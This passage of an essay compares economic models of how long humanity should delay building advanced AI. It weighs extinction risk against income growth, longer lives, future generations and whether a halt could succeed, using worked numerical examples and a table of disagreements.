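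The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom thinks older people generally have more to gain from an early launch. Yet Häggström, at 58, worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A person can want a delay for purely selfish reasons if the risk is high enough. In Bostrom's model, someone with 25 years left who puts AI risk at 50%, falling by 10% a year, should want to wait about six years.

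### How much is more income worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024), whose model of a shrinking population appeared in the previous section, weighs the danger of AI against economic growth to work out when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop. He imagines a planner who decides how long to use an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. His model therefore treats AI risk as a state risk, whereas Binder and Bostrom treat it as a transition risk. The planner can make people richer and then switch the AI off.

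Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone, and growth stops when people stop using it. Suppose also that a year of life at today's income is worth 6 units of welfare, where a 1% rise in today's income adds 0.01 units. If every 10% rise in income adds the same 0.1 units, however rich people are, the planner should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 units. At that level, the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction equals the gain from another year of growth. Reaching it takes 40 years, during which incomes rise about 55-fold and humanity has a one in three chance of dying out.

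Now suppose extra income matters less and less as people get richer, so that welfare can never rise above 7 (it equals 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is income relative to today's). The planner should stop after only four and a half years, with incomes up by 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. Both planners agree about what AI can do and how dangerous it is, but disagree about how much a very rich person gains from getting even richer.

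Bostrom notes that Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also helps people live longer. If AI halved a yearly death rate of 1%, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. Someone who valued all those years equally would accept any one-off extinction risk below 50%, even with no increase in income. Unlike money, extra years of life don't necessarily become less valuable as people get richer. Optimists who expect AI to cure diseases therefore have a better reason to accept risk than those who mainly expect it to raise incomes.

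Jones's planner can also make a collective decision about AI on society's behalf, which nobody can do in reality. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model* calls the assumption that society can make such a decision "a big if". In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) extends the model to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. A coding error made some of Houlden's original results on pausing wrong. With the corrected code, a pause is best in some cases.

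Besides waiting, people could spend money to make AI safer. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) lists a newer paper of his on how much to spend. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1% risk of death is worth over $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year.

### If future generations count most

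Someone who gives equal weight to everyone who might ever live has little reason to rush to get the benefits of AI. If humanity could last a billion years, a ten-year delay would lose a hundred-millionth of its future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it, a million times as much. Bostrom similarly argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely.

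On this view, the background risk should include only disasters from which humanity would never recover. Bostrom said in the discussion of his 2026 paper that a nuclear war or breakdown of order could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today should therefore count such a war in full, while someone who cares mostly about the distant future should count it only as far as it makes permanent ruin more likely. If a tenth of Case A's background risk comes from permanent disasters and AI risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is just over three decades, compared with eight months in Bostrom's model.

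People who care about the future don't always favour waiting, though. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2020 paper that humanity may be in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve humanity's long-term chances, even if it increased the danger at first. Someone who accepts this argument may care as much about future generations as someone who wants a long halt.

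### Where optimists and pessimists part

The next table shows where some typical positions fall in the model. The people in each row could agree on everything except the point in the last column.

| Would build sooner | Would wait longer | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 forecasting experiment | Concerned participants in the same experiment | AI risk now (p₀) |
| People who expect an engineered pandemic this century | People who expect good defences against one | Background risk (*s*) |
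| Carlsmith, who hopes AI will do much of the safety research | Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to make people more intelligent first | How quickly waiting reduces AI risk (pₜ) |
| People who count only those now alive | People who give most weight to future generations | Whose survival *s* and p₀ describe |
| People who think a rival will build AI anyway | People who think a joint halt could work | Whether anyone can choose to wait |
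| wolajacy, who fears that AI would never recover from a pause | Grace, who thinks people won't forget about AI | Whether the wait would end |

The most familiar disagreement is over p₀, the risk of building AI today, and it can be decisive. The forecasting experiment's median estimates were 0.12% for sceptics and 20% for concerned participants. If these were the values of p₀ and the background risk were 50% per century, the longest wait that could be worthwhile would be about two months for the typical sceptic and 32 years for the typical concerned participant. With a background risk of 5% per century, the sceptic's limit would still be little more than two years. An optimist who thinks AI is this safe hardly needs to consider the other parameters.

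Optimists and pessimists who agree about the danger may disagree about whether waiting is possible. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against racing to superintelligence, describes this division in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* Members of one camp typically call superintelligence inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so they want their own company or country to build it first. Members of the other think racing would lead to extinction, tyranny or loss of control. Tegmark says he invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence, and none did.

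The model can include disagreement about whether an attempted halt would succeed. Suppose that in Case A, a successful ten-year wait would cut AI risk from 20% to 5%, which gives humanity an 89% chance of survival. But if careful companies tried to arrange a halt and failed, a careless rival would build AI first, with a 25% risk. Trying to wait is better than building now only if the attempt has more than about a 37% chance of success. Someone who gives a halt a 60% chance should therefore support the attempt, and someone who gives it 10% should oppose it, even though both would prefer a successful halt to a race. If the only-collapse claim is true, a permanent halt without a collapse has no chance of success, but a ten-year one might still succeed.

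People who want to halt AI also disagree about whether anyone should ever build it. Several people who replied to Tegmark thought the disagreement made no difference for now, because "never" and "not until it's safe" both mean stopping today. But it matters a lot over centuries. Binder points out that if the background risk never falls below some minimum, humanity will eventually die out without AI, so people should build it at some point however dangerous it is.

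But the background risk might keep falling as people get better at preventing wars and pandemics. If the risk starts at 5% per century and halves every century, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving forever without advanced AI, which is better than the 80% chance from building it now. If the risk starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the chance is only about 29%.
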